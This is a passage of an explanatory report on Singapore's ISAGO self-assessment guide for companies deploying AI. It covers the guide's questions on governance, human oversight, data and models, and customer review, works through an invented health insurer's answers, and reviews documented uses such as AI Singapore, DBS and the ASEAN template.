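# ISAGO: Singapore's self-assessment guide for companies that deploy AI

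## What is ISAGO, and who is it for?

The Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO) is a voluntary guide from the Singapore government for companies that use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of its 36 pages consist of questions about how a company manages an AI system, such as who is responsible for it and whether customers can ask for a review of a decision that affected them. Next to the questions, the guide lists practices that the company could adopt. A company that works through ISAGO can see where its arrangements match or fall short of the recommendations in the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), a longer government document on how to deploy AI responsibly.

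S Iswaran, then Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, released the guide on 21 January 2020 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. He also announced the second edition of the Model Framework and a Compendium of Use Cases describing how particular organisations had applied the Framework (Iswaran, 2020, *Remarks by Minister S Iswaran at the Joint Press Conference*).

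### The bodies behind the guide

Two Singapore agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), developed ISAGO with an international organisation. *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes IMDA as a statutory board that develops and regulates the infocomm and media sectors, and the PDPC as the country's main authority on personal data. The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 designates IMDA as the PDPC, according to a footnote in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020). Tan Kiat How signed ISAGO's foreword as both chief executive of IMDA and Commissioner of the PDPC.

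The third partner was the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the part of the World Economic Forum that works with governments and companies on policy for new technologies. IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), the press release for the launch, traces the guide to a collaboration that IMDA and the centre announced in 2019. The Forum published the guide under its own copyright as *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020).

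Each partner's contribution is only partly documented. The PDPC, which had published the Model Framework, supplied much of ISAGO's reference material: its own data protection guidelines and practices that companies had shared with it. The centre brought an international audience, and Iswaran credited it with helping to promote the Model Framework to companies in Singapore and abroad through the Forum's platforms. In their forewords, Tan and Murat Sonmez, the managing director of the centre's network, both describe the drafting as joint work without specifying who did what. More than 60 organisations, many of them large technology and financial companies, also contributed.

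### The Model Framework

ISAGO is hard to understand without the Model Framework, the document it accompanies, because it has no glossary and relies on the Framework for definitions and explanations. The PDPC released the first edition of the Framework in January 2019, adapting a discussion paper it had issued in June 2018. Governments and international bodies had already produced many lists of ethical principles for AI, and the PDPC wanted to turn the common ones into practices a company could carry out, rather than write new principles.

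The Framework is based on two principles. The first is that organisations that use AI to make decisions should make the process explainable, transparent and fair. PDPC concedes that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are "impossible to attain", but expects organisations to pursue them as far as possible. The second is that AI systems should be human-centric, meaning that people's interests, including their safety and well-being, should be the primary consideration when organisations design, develop and deploy them.

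Neither principle is specific enough for a company to check itself against. The Framework therefore sorts its recommendations into four areas of ordinary management:

- Internal governance structures and measures: who in the company answers for AI, what training staff receive and how the company controls risk.
- The level of human involvement in decisions: how far a person should make, supervise or stay out of a decision, given how likely and how severe the harm from a mistake would be.
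- Operations management: how the company selects, builds and maintains AI models and the data that go into them.
- Stakeholder interaction and communication: what the company tells customers and others about its AI, and how it handles their questions and complaints.

ISAGO opens with a short section on whether a company has good reason to use AI for the task, then follows the same four areas.

The second edition of the Framework, released on the same day as ISAGO, mostly refined the first. The PDPC added examples from companies to every section and widened the fourth area, which had previously covered only customer relations. It also added several technical measures, including robustness (how well a model handles unexpected input), reproducibility (whether an independent team using the same method and the company's documentation would get the same or very similar results), and auditability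 (whether a company has kept the records an assessor would need). ISAGO, the second edition's companion, contains questions on all of these.

The second edition also clarified the PDPC's position on algorithm audits, which examine how the algorithms in a model operate. An audit should take place only where it is necessary and a regulator requests it as part of a forensic investigation. Companies that use ISAGO are therefore reviewing their own management of AI, and are not expected to commission an algorithm audit to complete it.

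### Intended users and exclusions

ISAGO is for organisations that procure and deploy AI to offer products or services to customers. The World Economic Forum text gives the examples of a retailer that uses AI to recommend products to shoppers based on their profiles, and an insurer that uses AI to set a premium and approve an application. A poor recommendation does the shopper little harm, since the shopper still decides whether to buy, but a wrong decision by the insurer's system could leave someone paying too much or without cover. ISAGO is meant to serve both companies, and its users are supposed to adjust their effort to the potential harm.

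A company can also use the guide for AI that does not involve customers. This includes AI that improves its internal operations, such as a system that flags anomalies in transactions to the relevant department, and AI that it uses in working with other organisations.

The Model Framework distinguishes companies that deploy AI from "AI solution providers", which develop it. ISAGO is written for deployers, such as a bank that buys fraud-detection software, rather than for the firm that sells it. Some companies build the systems they deploy and so play both roles. This may be why the guide contains so many questions about training data and model testing, which a company that only buys AI would struggle to answer without its supplier's help.

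ISAGO's one explicit exclusion is for organisations that deploy "updated commercial off-the-shelf software packages that happen to incorporate AI". The Model Framework contains the same exception. Neither document gives a reason, but a plausible one is that a company whose accounting package gains an AI feature through a routine update has not really decided to deploy AI, and has little control over how the feature works. The boundary is harder to apply when a company connects a standard product to its own customer records or lets it answer customers, because the software is still off the shelf but the company has made its own deployment decision. Such companies have to judge for themselves whether the guide applies, though the safer reading, given the guide's purpose, is that it does.

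The PDPC describes the Framework as suitable for organisations of any size, in any sector, selling to consumers or to other businesses. It also describes the Framework as guidance for organisations deploying AI "at scale", which refers to the size of the deployment, but it sets no threshold. The guidance is addressed to the private sector, although the PDPC encourages public agencies to adapt it for the sectors they oversee. It applies mainly to machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from data, and less to software that follows a decision tree.

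Tan's foreword also mentions experts in AI governance, who could use ISAGO to help a company implement the Framework or to assess how well it has done so. Iswaran said in Davos that the guide would "pave the way for future peer assessment". ISAGO is mainly for self-assessment, but its sponsors hoped from the start that outsiders would use it too.

### Legal standing

Neither ISAGO nor the Model Framework creates any legal duty. Companies don't have to complete ISAGO or submit their answers to anyone, and there is no penalty for answering badly or ignoring it.

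PDPC warns that adopting the Framework "will not absolve organisations from compliance with current laws and regulations". A company could follow every suggestion in ISAGO and still break the law, though several of the suggestions in effect restate legal requirements. The guide refers repeatedly to the Personal Data Protection Act, which governs how organisations handle personal data. It also cites the Competition Act, because AI systems might produce collusive outcomes, and the 2017 road traffic rules for trials of autonomous vehicles. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which is now responsible for AI policy, has since made the same point about AI in general. In a parliamentary answer of October 2025, MDDI (2025) listed the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act among the broad laws that cover many AI risks.

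Sector rules vary more, because some are law and others are guidance. The PDPC names finance, healthcare and law as sectors with their own requirements. Its example from finance is a set of guidance principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, published in 2018 by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator. Guidance can gain force over time. In a written answer of July 2026, MDDI (2026) said that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. Finance has since moved in that direction. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority has issued AI risk management guidelines, with supervisory expectations that firms must meet by 7 October 2027. The insurer in ISAGO's own example would now have to satisfy its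 regulator first and could treat ISAGO as optional.

According to the PDPC, following the Framework helps an organisation demonstrate that it has accountability-based practices for managing and protecting data. This modest legal benefit could matter if a customer or regulator later challenges a decision, but it is only evidence of effort and does not give the organisation immunity.

### Why the government chose voluntary guidance

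The officials who launched ISAGO presented it as a way to encourage the use of AI as much as to restrain it. PDPC's *Model AI Framework First Edition* (2019) had already set out this aim, proposing a common approach to give industry greater certainty and promote AI adoption while still meeting regulatory imperatives. In Davos a year later, Iswaran spoke of turning ethical principles into "pragmatic measures that businesses can adopt voluntarily". The IMDA press release called this a balanced approach that could facilitate innovation, safeguard consumers and serve as a reference point for other countries.

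In one of ISAGO's two forewords, Tan writes that people expect large benefits from AI but are anxious about its effects on work, ethics and accountability. Tan's answer is to take concrete steps that build trust, while admitting that there are still "many more questions than answers". In the other, Sonmez similarly writes about maximising the benefits of new technology while reducing its unintended consequences, and presents the guide as a way for organisations to find and close gaps in their own processes.

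None of these texts argues directly against legislation, but *Governing AI* (2025), an article in ETHOS, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, makes that argument more clearly. It holds that the government cannot anticipate every risk in a fast-moving field, that laws passed too early may prove ineffective or have drawbacks, and that any regulation has to be practical and enforceable. Existing laws already cover some of the harms, and the government prefers to fill gaps in them as they appear. This is a reasonable case for waiting, but it comes from the government itself and does not address an obvious weakness of voluntary guidance, which is that the companies most likely to use a self-assessment guide are probably those that already take the risks seriously.

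In February 2026 the MP Cai Yinzhou asked how the ministry intended to audit AI models for compliance with the Model Framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and pointed to the practical support it had sought to provide. When Cai asked in August whether requirements for high-consequence uses would become mandatory, MDDI (2026) referred to its July answer that the need for regulation depends on how an organisation deploys the technology, what harm may follow and whether existing measures work. By October 2026 the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

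### Whether the 2020 text is still current

The January 2020 edition of ISAGO appears to be the current one. IMDA and the PDPC called it a "living document" when they published it, which suggests that they expected to revise it, but there is no sign that they have. IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore*, an overview page last updated in July 2025, still lists ISAGO as the companion guide to the Model Framework and mentions no later edition of either. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, a legal commentary for companies entering the market, also lists ISAGO among the available tools.

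Its age shows in places. The annex lists international AI standards that were still in development at the time. In the foreword to the second edition of the Framework, Iswaran gave GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, as an example of how far AI had advanced. The government has since published separate frameworks for later technology. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up, have issued one for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. IMDA's page now describes the 2020 Framework as covering "Traditional AI", its term for systems that predict, classify or recommend. A third framework, for AI agents that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, followed in January 2026. Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's note, records an update to it in May.

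The civil service article in ETHOS maintains that the 2020 Framework remains relevant for traditional AI, and most of ISAGO's questions would suit a credit-scoring model as well now as they did in 2020. A company that deploys an AI agent or a chatbot built on a large language model would also need the newer frameworks, which may change again soon. In October 2026, Tan Kiat How, who signed ISAGO's foreword and is now Senior Minister of State at MDDI, said the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026).

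## What does ISAGO ask, and how would a company work through it?

ISAGO has 64 questions in five sections. The World Economic Forum text lists the questions in the left column and suggested practices in the right. Question 5.14, for instance, is whether the company provides a channel for feedback or queries, and the suggested practices include a hotline and a minimum response time. Most practices begin with "Consider" or "Consider whether it is necessary". Some questions share a list of practices, so a company can't always tell which practice applies to which question.

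| Section of ISAGO | Questions | Marked "Relevant only in limited scenarios" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives of deploying AI | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Internal governance | 9 | 0 |
| 3. Human involvement in decisions | 4 | 1 |
| 4. Operations management | 32 | 9 |
| 5. Stakeholder communication | 16 | 3 |
| Total | 64 | 13 |

Half of the questions therefore concern data and models. The 13 marked questions are 3.4, 4.3, 4.11, 4.12, 4.15, 4.16, 4.19, 4.30 to 4.32, 5.5, 5.12 and 5.13. Question 5.6, on how an AI decision affects individuals and whether it is reversible, directly follows a marked question but starts a new page without the label. It appears to be meant for everyone, because the Model Framework gives the same advice under general disclosure.

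The label is best read as a hint about priorities. For example, it appears on question 4.16, about whether the training data fully represent the conditions in which the model will work, even though a mismatch could harm almost any model.

ISAGO has few instructions on procedure, and none on who should answer the questions or how long the assessment should take. Many of the questions refer to "the identified AI solution", so a company with several AI systems would have to answer them separately for each, though it could mostly reuse its answers on governance. It would also need people from several departments, because a data scientist is unlikely to know what the complaints team can do for a customer.

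Suppose an insurer sells health cover online and uses a model to approve or refuse applications. It receives 10,000 applications a month. The insurer and its figures are invented.

### Purpose and responsibility

In question 1.2, part of the opening section on objectives, the company weighs the expected benefits of using the system responsibly against the costs. PDPC advises companies to consider an alternative without AI if the costs of using the system ethically outweigh the benefits. Question 1.3 is whether the use fits the company's core values and society's expectations, and the practices listed with it include writing a code of ethics.

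The insurer's underwriters, who decide on applications, spend 15 minutes on each one, or 2,500 hours a month in total. Under 1.2, the insurer records that the model would save most of this time, and weighs this saving against the cost of testing, monitoring and handling complaints. It could have done less, because the question is only whether the company has "considered conducting an assessment". A company that considered one and decided against it could truthfully answer yes.

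Questions 2.1 to 2.4 are about oversight. The company checks whether an existing structure can oversee its AI, creates one if not, secures the support of its board or senior management, and defines who is responsible for what. ISAGO describes both centralised and decentralised oversight. In a centralised company, departments go to senior management or an ethics committee about any system that is not clearly low-risk. In a decentralised one, they decide for themselves, using lists of permitted and prohibited uses.

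ISAGO also suggests that one team oversee the methods and deployment while a separate team validates the model. If either team has strong concerns about the project, it cannot end the project alone, but both teams can test further. This arrangement prevents a single objector from ending a project, but does not establish who can end it.

Under 2.4, the insurer divides responsibility between business and technical staff, as ISAGO suggests. The head of underwriting is responsible for the business rules, and the head of data science for data quality, security and errors. The insurer finds its first gap when it writes this down: nobody has clear authority to suspend the model if it starts to go wrong.

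The rest of the section covers staff training and risk management. Staff who work with the model should be able to interpret its output and detect bias in data, and other staff should know whom to tell about a problem.

The Monetary Authority's AI risk management guidelines overlap with this section. The Authority expects boards and senior management to oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, Benicia Tan reports in the Business Times article *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). The parts on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the policy, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Answers to ISAGO's second section could help the insurer prepare for the 2027 date, and answers to its fourth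 section for the 2028 date.

### Harm and human control

The company's answers to the four questions in the third section determine how much the system may decide by itself. Under 3.1, the company assesses how likely the system is to harm people or organisations, and how severe the harm would be. ISAGO suggests listing everyone affected, inside and outside the company, and testing the system with groups of customers.

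The insurer lists several possible harms. A wrongly refused applicant might face a hospital bill without cover, a wrongly approved one might cost the insurer money, and a run of bad decisions could damage its reputation. It then uses a matrix from the Model Framework to rate each harm as high or low in severity and in probability. PDPC lets each company decide how to define and calculate harm because both vary by sector. The insurer rates a wrong refusal as severe but fairly unlikely.

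The risk of automating a decision depends as much on the product as on the technology. PDPC gives automated approval of online travel insurance as an example of a use that may carry lower risk. A traveller who is refused a policy can usually buy another, but someone refused health cover may have a medical condition that other insurers will also refuse to cover.

Under 3.2, the company uses this assessment to choose among three approaches:

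- Human in the loop: the system only recommends, and a person makes every decision. ISAGO suggests this where human judgement would significantly improve the result, as in pricing bids for commodities worth millions of dollars.
- Human over the loop: the system runs under the supervision of a person who can take control when something unexpected happens. PDPC compares this to a driver who changes the route that a navigation system has planned.
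- Human out of the loop: the system decides and nobody can override it. ISAGO suggests this where reviewing each decision is impractical, as when a model makes thousands or millions of small decisions about restocking shops.

Two companies could use the matrix, make the same assessment of harm and still justify different approaches. PDPC works through one simple case, an online shop that recommends food, and concludes that no human needs to be involved because the severity is low. It does not assign an approach to each of the other combinations in the matrix. It mentions other factors, including whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. ISAGO adds the company's appetite for risk, the customer's experience and the cost of manual review.

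Companies often cite volume as a reason not to have people review an AI system's decisions. The ride-hailing company Grab told PDPC that it makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, which is too many for staff to review. The insurer receives 10,000 applications a month, about as many as the allocations Grab makes in two minutes. It can argue that reviewing every application is expensive, but not that it is impossible.

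The insurer chooses human over the loop and adopts a confidence threshold, a practice that ISAGO lists there. For each application, the model produces a decision and an estimate of how likely that decision is to be right. The insurer sets the threshold at 85%, and an underwriter reviews any application that falls below it. In a typical month, that is 800 of the 10,000 applications, or 8%. At 15 minutes each, these reviews take 200 hours, instead of the 2,500 needed to review every application. A higher threshold would send more cases to staff.

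A threshold catches the cases where the model's confidence is low, but a mistake may do more harm in other cases. The model decides the other 9,200 applications alone and refuses 1,500 of them. If only 2% of those refusals are wrong, 30 people a month are wrongly refused cover without anyone having looked at their application. The insurer could send every refusal to an underwriter, which would fit its own rating of the harm better but take another 375 hours a month. ISAGO allows for this but doesn't suggest it. The insurer should also check that the confidence estimates are reliable, since a model can give a wrong decision a high confidence score.

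The arrangement is a mixture, because a person decides the 800 doubtful cases but nobody reviews the other 9,200 individually. It counts as human over the loop in PDPC's sense only if someone also watches the model as a whole and can step in, so the gap the insurer found under 2.4 matters here too.

Question 3.3 concerns what happens after launch. ISAGO suggests reviewing and retraining a model more often if the patterns it relies on change quickly, as in detecting phishing, than if they change slowly, as in recognising cats. The insurer can skip question 3.4, which covers safety-critical systems where staff must be able to take control. It would still be useful to follow one practice listed beside that question and send a case to a person when its data fall outside the range of the training data. For example, if the insurer's model had learned only from applicants under 70, an underwriter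 should see an application from someone aged 85.

### Data and models

In the fourth section, questions 4.1 to 4.21 are about data, and questions 4.22 to 4.32 are about algorithms and models. Question 4.2 is whether the company can trace the lineage of its data, meaning where the data came from, how the company collected and changed them, and where they ended up. PDPC describes backward lineage, which traces data from use to source, and forward lineage, which traces them from source to use. A company can combine the two.

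Under 4.2, the insurer records that its model learned from six years of past applications. It can trace most of them to its own forms, but a fifth came from a broker it bought, and nobody knows how the broker handled missing medical details. This is a second gap. The insurer can try to reconstruct the history, or train the model without those records and see whether its decisions change. It should also answer 4.12, on data that people have labelled or edited, even though that question is marked "limited scenarios". The model learned from underwriters' past decisions, so it would have learned their mistakes and prejudices too.

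Questions 4.13 and 4.14 are about bias in the dataset. Under 4.14, ISAGO advises companies to avoid removing attributes from the data too early. If an insurer deleted applicants' sex, other fields, such as occupation, could still reveal it, and the insurer could no longer check whether they did. ISAGO therefore suggests measuring which fields predict a sensitive attribute, and whether those fields have a real causal link to the outcome or merely stand in for that attribute.

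Under 4.18, the company tests the model on different demographic groups. The insurer finds that its model approves 90% of men and 74% of women. ISAGO has no rule for deciding whether this difference is acceptable. The Model Framework describes how pymetrics, a hiring software company, uses the "four-fifths rule" from US employment practice, under which the selection rate for a protected group must be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group. The insurer's ratio is 82%, so it would pass, but a difference of 16 percentage points still needs an explanation. The insurer records the result and asks its actuaries whether expected claims differ enough between men and women to explain the difference in approval rates.

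Question 4.21 is about reinforcement bias, which can arise when a company retrains a model on data that the model has already influenced. If the insurer's model refuses most people with asthma, for example, few of them become customers and the next version has little evidence about them. ISAGO lists practices for this question together with 4.20, on keeping datasets up to date. One of them is a test for data drift, a change in the incoming data since training. The insurer could run it as follows:

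1. It takes 20,000 applications from the training period and 20,000 from the past two months, and marks each with its period.
2. It removes dates, reference numbers and anything else that would give the period away directly.
3. It trains a second model on part of this data to guess which period an application comes from.
4. It tests the second model on the remaining applications. Since the two groups are equal in size, random guessing would be right about half the time.
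5. If the second model does no better than that, it has found no sign of drift. If it is right 70% of the time, the applications have changed, and the fields it relied on show how.

Suppose the result is 70%, mainly because applicants are younger now that the insurer sells through a new app. Following ISAGO, the insurer would then review the data and perhaps retrain the main model.

This test compares only applications, so it would miss a rise in hospital costs that makes the same kinds of customers more expensive to insure. Another practice on the list may catch this. The insurer trains a "challenger" model on newer data and runs it alongside the main model without letting it make decisions. If the challenger consistently does better, old patterns may no longer hold. But the insurer sees claims only from people it has accepted, so neither method can show that it should have accepted someone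 it refused. To find out, the insurer would need underwriters to review a sample of refusals.

If a model's results do not give the desired mix of men and women, ISAGO suggests that the company consider running a separate model for each gender and combining the results. This deliberately treats men and women differently, so a company should take legal advice before trying it.

In its questions on models, ISAGO first suggests that companies prioritize explainability, robustness and regular tuning. Under 4.24, the company considers whether it can explain how the model arrives at a prediction. ISAGO names several techniques for this, including SHAP, which estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a decision. A company can also use a simpler model that is easier to explain, or ask its supplier for help.

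Where explanation is not practical, 4.25 covers lesser alternatives, chiefly checking that the model is repeatable, meaning that it makes the same decision when given the same case. This gives much weaker assurance than an explanation, because a repeatable model can still be consistently unfair. Counterfactual fairness testing, also listed there, goes further. The company changes a sensitive attribute such as race and checks whether the decision changes. Under 4.26, on robustness, ISAGO suggests testing the model with unexpected inputs and having a backup procedure in case it fails.

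Questions 4.30 to 4.32 cover traceability, reproducibility and auditability, and all three are labelled "limited scenarios". ISAGO explains that these measures can take more resources and may matter only for purposes such as accreditation. The insurer should probably answer at least 4.30, on documenting the data and processes behind a model's decisions. Without that record, the insurer would struggle to explain an old refusal to a customer or the regulator.

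### Telling customers and reviewing decisions

The last section covers what the company tells people and how they can respond. Question 5.4 is whether the company tells them that its products or services use AI. The practices range from putting a notice on a chatbot's opening page to telling consumers which data fields mattered most to a decision. The insurer already mentions AI in its privacy policy, but it records under 5.4 that it will also say so on the application form, where people are more likely to read it.

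Applicants may find it more useful to know what would have changed the outcome than to read a technical account of the model. PDPC gives the example of telling someone that they would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower. ISAGO covers such explanations under 5.5. They work less well in health insurance, since an applicant can't change their medical history, but they could at least reveal that the insurer had relied on incorrect information.

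Question 5.13 is whether people can opt out of the AI system, either by default or on request. The right column has only one suggestion, to tell users the consequences of opting out. PDPC gives more detail, listing factors such as the risk to the individual, the reversibility of the decision and the cost of running a parallel process. The insurer already has underwriters for doubtful cases, so an opt-out would be fairly cheap. If 3% of applicants used it, staff would have at most 300 more applications to review each month.

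The insurer's clearest gap is under 5.16, on whether users can ask for a review of important AI decisions that affected them. It has a telephone hotline and could answer yes to 5.14, on feedback channels, but the hotline staff can only read out the reason for a refusal. None of the 1,500 applicants whom the model refuses each month can reach a person who could change the decision. PDPC considers it reasonable to offer human review where a fully automated decision may have a material effect, and a refusal of health cover surely qualifies. If one in five of the refused applicants asked for a review, underwriters would need another 75 hours a month.

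### No score and no required evidence

After answering the questions, the insurer has a list of gaps but no overall result, because ISAGO has no score or pass mark. It also doesn't weight the questions, so it doesn't show that the missing review process matters more than an untidy data format, for example. ISAGO has no space for answers, and although it encourages companies to document how they develop their governance process, it does not require evidence for any answer. The insurer could answer yes to 4.18 without keeping the test results, whereas AI Verify, the government's later testing framework, has fields for evidence. Question 5.8 covers whether the company has shared an evaluation of its AI governance with relevant stakeholders, but using the guide, sharing an evaluation and publishing the answers are all voluntary.

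Under ISAGO, companies "should not attempt to implement all the practices and considerations", because some will not apply to them. They should adopt what suits their business, resources and legal obligations, in proportion to the potential harm. This is sensible up to a point. A shop that uses AI to recommend snacks would gain little from paying an independent team to reproduce its model's results, and giving it a higher score for doing so would be misleading.

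The same flexibility lets a company dismiss an awkward question as irrelevant, and ISAGO does not require it to explain why. The insurer could guard against this by writing down why it skipped each question and having someone outside the project check the reasons.

Other self-assessment tools are more structured. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)*, updated in February 2026, has fixed answers and instructions on where to go next. For example, a company that answers no to the question of whether it keeps a record of its AI systems skips to the next section. Fixed answers are easier to compare across companies, but a company that answers yes can still be mistaken or too generous to itself.

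*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment* (2023), a review of frameworks including Singapore's Model Framework, found that they relied mainly on assessors' subjective answers to questions or checklists, and recommended developing objective tools. The insurer can already answer parts of ISAGO with measurements, by calculating approval rates under 4.18 and testing for drift under 4.21. However, its rating of a wrong refusal as severe but unlikely is a judgement, and a different team at the same company might have rated it differently and given the model more or less freedom.

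## Who has used ISAGO, and is there evidence that it works?

Neither IMDA nor the PDPC appears to have published a count of the companies that have completed ISAGO. The government has published figures for organisations that contributed to the guide and for those that adopted the Model Framework, but neither figure measures how many companies use ISAGO.

### Contributors, adopters and users

In January 2020, Iswaran said that over 60 organisations had contributed to ISAGO. The acknowledgements in the World Economic Forum text thank 44 by name for their feedback, including technology companies such as Google and Alibaba, several banks and insurers, two universities and IKEA. Neither source explains why the numbers differ. Commenting on a draft also did not commit a company to using the finished guide.

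Iswaran also said that 15 organisations had "taken up or aligned themselves to" the Framework. IMDA wrote "fifteen" in the headline of its press release and "over fifteen" in a footnote. Fifteen matches IMDA's annex, which lists eight organisations featured in the Framework and eight in the Compendium of Use Cases, with the pharmaceutical company MSD on both lists. The figure seems to be a count of organisations whose practices the government had written up, not a survey result. Ten of the 15 are also among the 44 organisations acknowledged in ISAGO for their feedback. All 15 had adopted the Framework or aligned with it by the day ISAGO came out, so the count doesn't measure use of the published guide.

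Later official statements are vaguer. IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024) refers to "a diverse range of organisations" taking up the Framework's measures. MDDI told Parliament in February 2026 that IMDA had published data on AI adoption every year since 2023. But use of ISAGO would be harder to track, because companies can use the guide without telling anyone.

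The Manpower Research and Statistics Department, a government body, surveyed 2,560 private-sector employers between January and March 2026. Most had not yet adopted AI. Larger firms were moving towards more structured measures, including governance frameworks (37.5%), while smaller firms focused on training staff and providing tools, according to the news site TechNode Global. These frameworks might draw on ISAGO, but they could just as well come from a foreign parent company or an international standard.

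### AI Singapore's checklist

*Volume 2* of PDPC's Compendium describes the clearest documented use of ISAGO, which is by AI Singapore, the national AI programme. Under a scheme called 100 Experiments, an organisation proposes a problem that no off-the-shelf AI product can solve. AI Singapore's researchers then spend 9 to 18 months building a system for it, and the organisation contributes half the resources. AI Singapore had started over 50 of these projects when PDPC published the account.

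Each proposal goes through four stages of review:

1. Engineers and business staff assess whether AI would be worth more than a simpler solution, such as data analytics or redesigned software.
2. Engineers check whether the organisation has enough data, of good enough quality, to develop a model.
3. AI Singapore and the organisation prepare a technical proposal and assess it against AI Singapore's governance and ethics protocols, which closely follow the Framework. Project teams also use a checklist that draws on ISAGO, the Framework and other material.
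4. A committee made up of the Director of AI Innovation and five heads of engineering departments reviews the application.

AI Singapore's management committee then votes on the project.

PDPC does not reproduce the checklist, so outsiders can't see how many of ISAGO's questions are in it or whether an answer has ever stopped a project. AI Singapore is also an unusual user. It builds AI systems for other organisations, whereas ISAGO is mainly for companies that deploy them. As a national programme, it has more reason than a private company to follow a government guide.

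PDPC does report results for some of the projects. At IBM's manufacturing business in Singapore, quality engineers at first reviewed every prediction a model made about defective products. They later reviewed only the batches it flagged as high-risk, which moved the system from human in the loop to human over the loop. RenalTeam, a dialysis provider, tested a model that predicts which patients are likely to need hospital treatment. Its nurses recorded their own predictions for a month, and AI Singapore then ran the model on the same patients' data. The model's precision was 36% better than the nurses', meaning that a smaller share of its warnings were false, but PDPC gives no figure for the patients it missed. These results describe how well the models performed, so they don't show whether the checklist helped.

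### DBS Bank's anti-money-laundering model

The first volume of PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* describes eight organisations. One is DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia by assets, whose case shows how much work it can take to follow the Framework's recommendations.

DBS had a surveillance system, without AI, that raised alerts about possible money laundering. Some of the alerts were false, and staff had to review them manually, so the bank built a model to estimate how likely each alert was to be false. DBS did not review alerts that the model classified as false with high confidence. Staff reviewed the others and examined those with a high risk rating in detail. DBS chose this human-over-the-loop approach after considering the Framework's matrix of severity and probability, among other things.

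DBS put its use of data through three checks. The first covered law, compliance, security and data quality. The second applied the bank's PURE principles, which require its use of data to be purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable. The third covered the technical requirements in the bank's policy on models. A committee of senior leaders from different units oversaw this process. Another committee, responsible for the bank's models for detecting financial crime, reviewed the model's evaluation and deployment, and the head of legal and compliance gave the final approval.

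DBS trained the model on about 8,000 alerts from one year and tested it on about 4,500 others from a six-month period. It then ran the model alongside the existing system for four months, which produced about 4,600 more alerts. Development and testing took almost two years. After launch, the machine learning team monitored the model every month and reviewed it every six months, and the financial crime committee had to approve any adjustment.

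According to PDPC, the model saved staff considerable time. PDPC doesn't say how much, or how often the model dismissed an alert about a transaction that was in fact suspicious. That error rate would be the most important number for judging the system, since nobody reviews the alerts that the model dismisses with high confidence. DBS has a good reason not to publish details of its surveillance, because criminals could use them to avoid detection. DBS does report the model's performance to its board and to regulators.

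The case illustrates the Framework but does not show that DBS used ISAGO. PDPC released the case on the same day as ISAGO, when the model was already in operation, and relates the bank's practices only to the Framework. Some of those practices predate ISAGO. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *How DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank, is capturing the full value* dates the PURE principles to 2018, though DBS's *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance* says the bank began using them in 2019. The research firm Celent gave DBS an award in 2025 for a responsible AI framework covering more than 800 models, and describes that framework as an internal project.

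The companies may have influenced ISAGO rather than the other way round. The PDPC drew on practices that companies had shared with it, and ISAGO's suggestion of a confidence threshold resembles what DBS did. The link is clearer for Callsign, a London company that provides identity checks to banks and other businesses. In the Compendium, Callsign considers the "user experience of its clients' customers" when it helps a bank decide how far to involve staff. The same phrase appears under ISAGO's question 3.2, where it is slightly out of place because most of the guide's readers serve their customers directly. Callsign and DBS would probably have done well on ISAGO's questions, but partly because the guide recommends things they were already doing.

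### The ASEAN template

ISAGO has had a more visible influence on the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, published in 2024 by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional bloc that includes Singapore. This voluntary guide for developers and deployers of traditional AI covers the same four areas as the Model Framework. Its Annex A is a risk assessment template that ASEAN describes as "adapted from" ISAGO.

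The template has 39 questions, compared with 64 in ISAGO, in the same five sections. Many are almost identical, including those on data lineage, robustness and tests on different demographic groups. The template even refers to Singapore's data protection law as an example, though it is for companies across the region. But ASEAN changed some questions in ways that matter:

| Subject | ISAGO | ASEAN template |
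|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | Has the company considered conducting an assessment? | Has someone done the assessment? |
| Harm | Did the company assess the impact? | How likely and how severe is the harm? |
| Safety-critical systems | Did the company ensure that staff can take control? | How will staff take control, or can the system disengage itself? |
| Data from third parties | Did the company assess and manage the risks? | What are the risks? |
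| Review of decisions | Can users ask for a review? | No such question |

The first four changes make it harder to give an empty answer. A company can't answer "yes" when asked how severe a harm would be. ASEAN also added a column for responses, so a completed template leaves a record that a manager or auditor could read later.

The last change weakens the template. ASEAN kept a question about channels for feedback and enquiries but dropped ISAGO's question 5.16, on reviewing decisions that have affected people. The invented health insurer could complete the ASEAN template without noticing that its applicants have no way to appeal.

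The template shows that officials elsewhere in the region found ISAGO worth adapting, but not how many companies have filled it in. The company examples in the ASEAN guide, like those in the Compendium, describe governance practices rather than completed assessments.

### Evidence of effect

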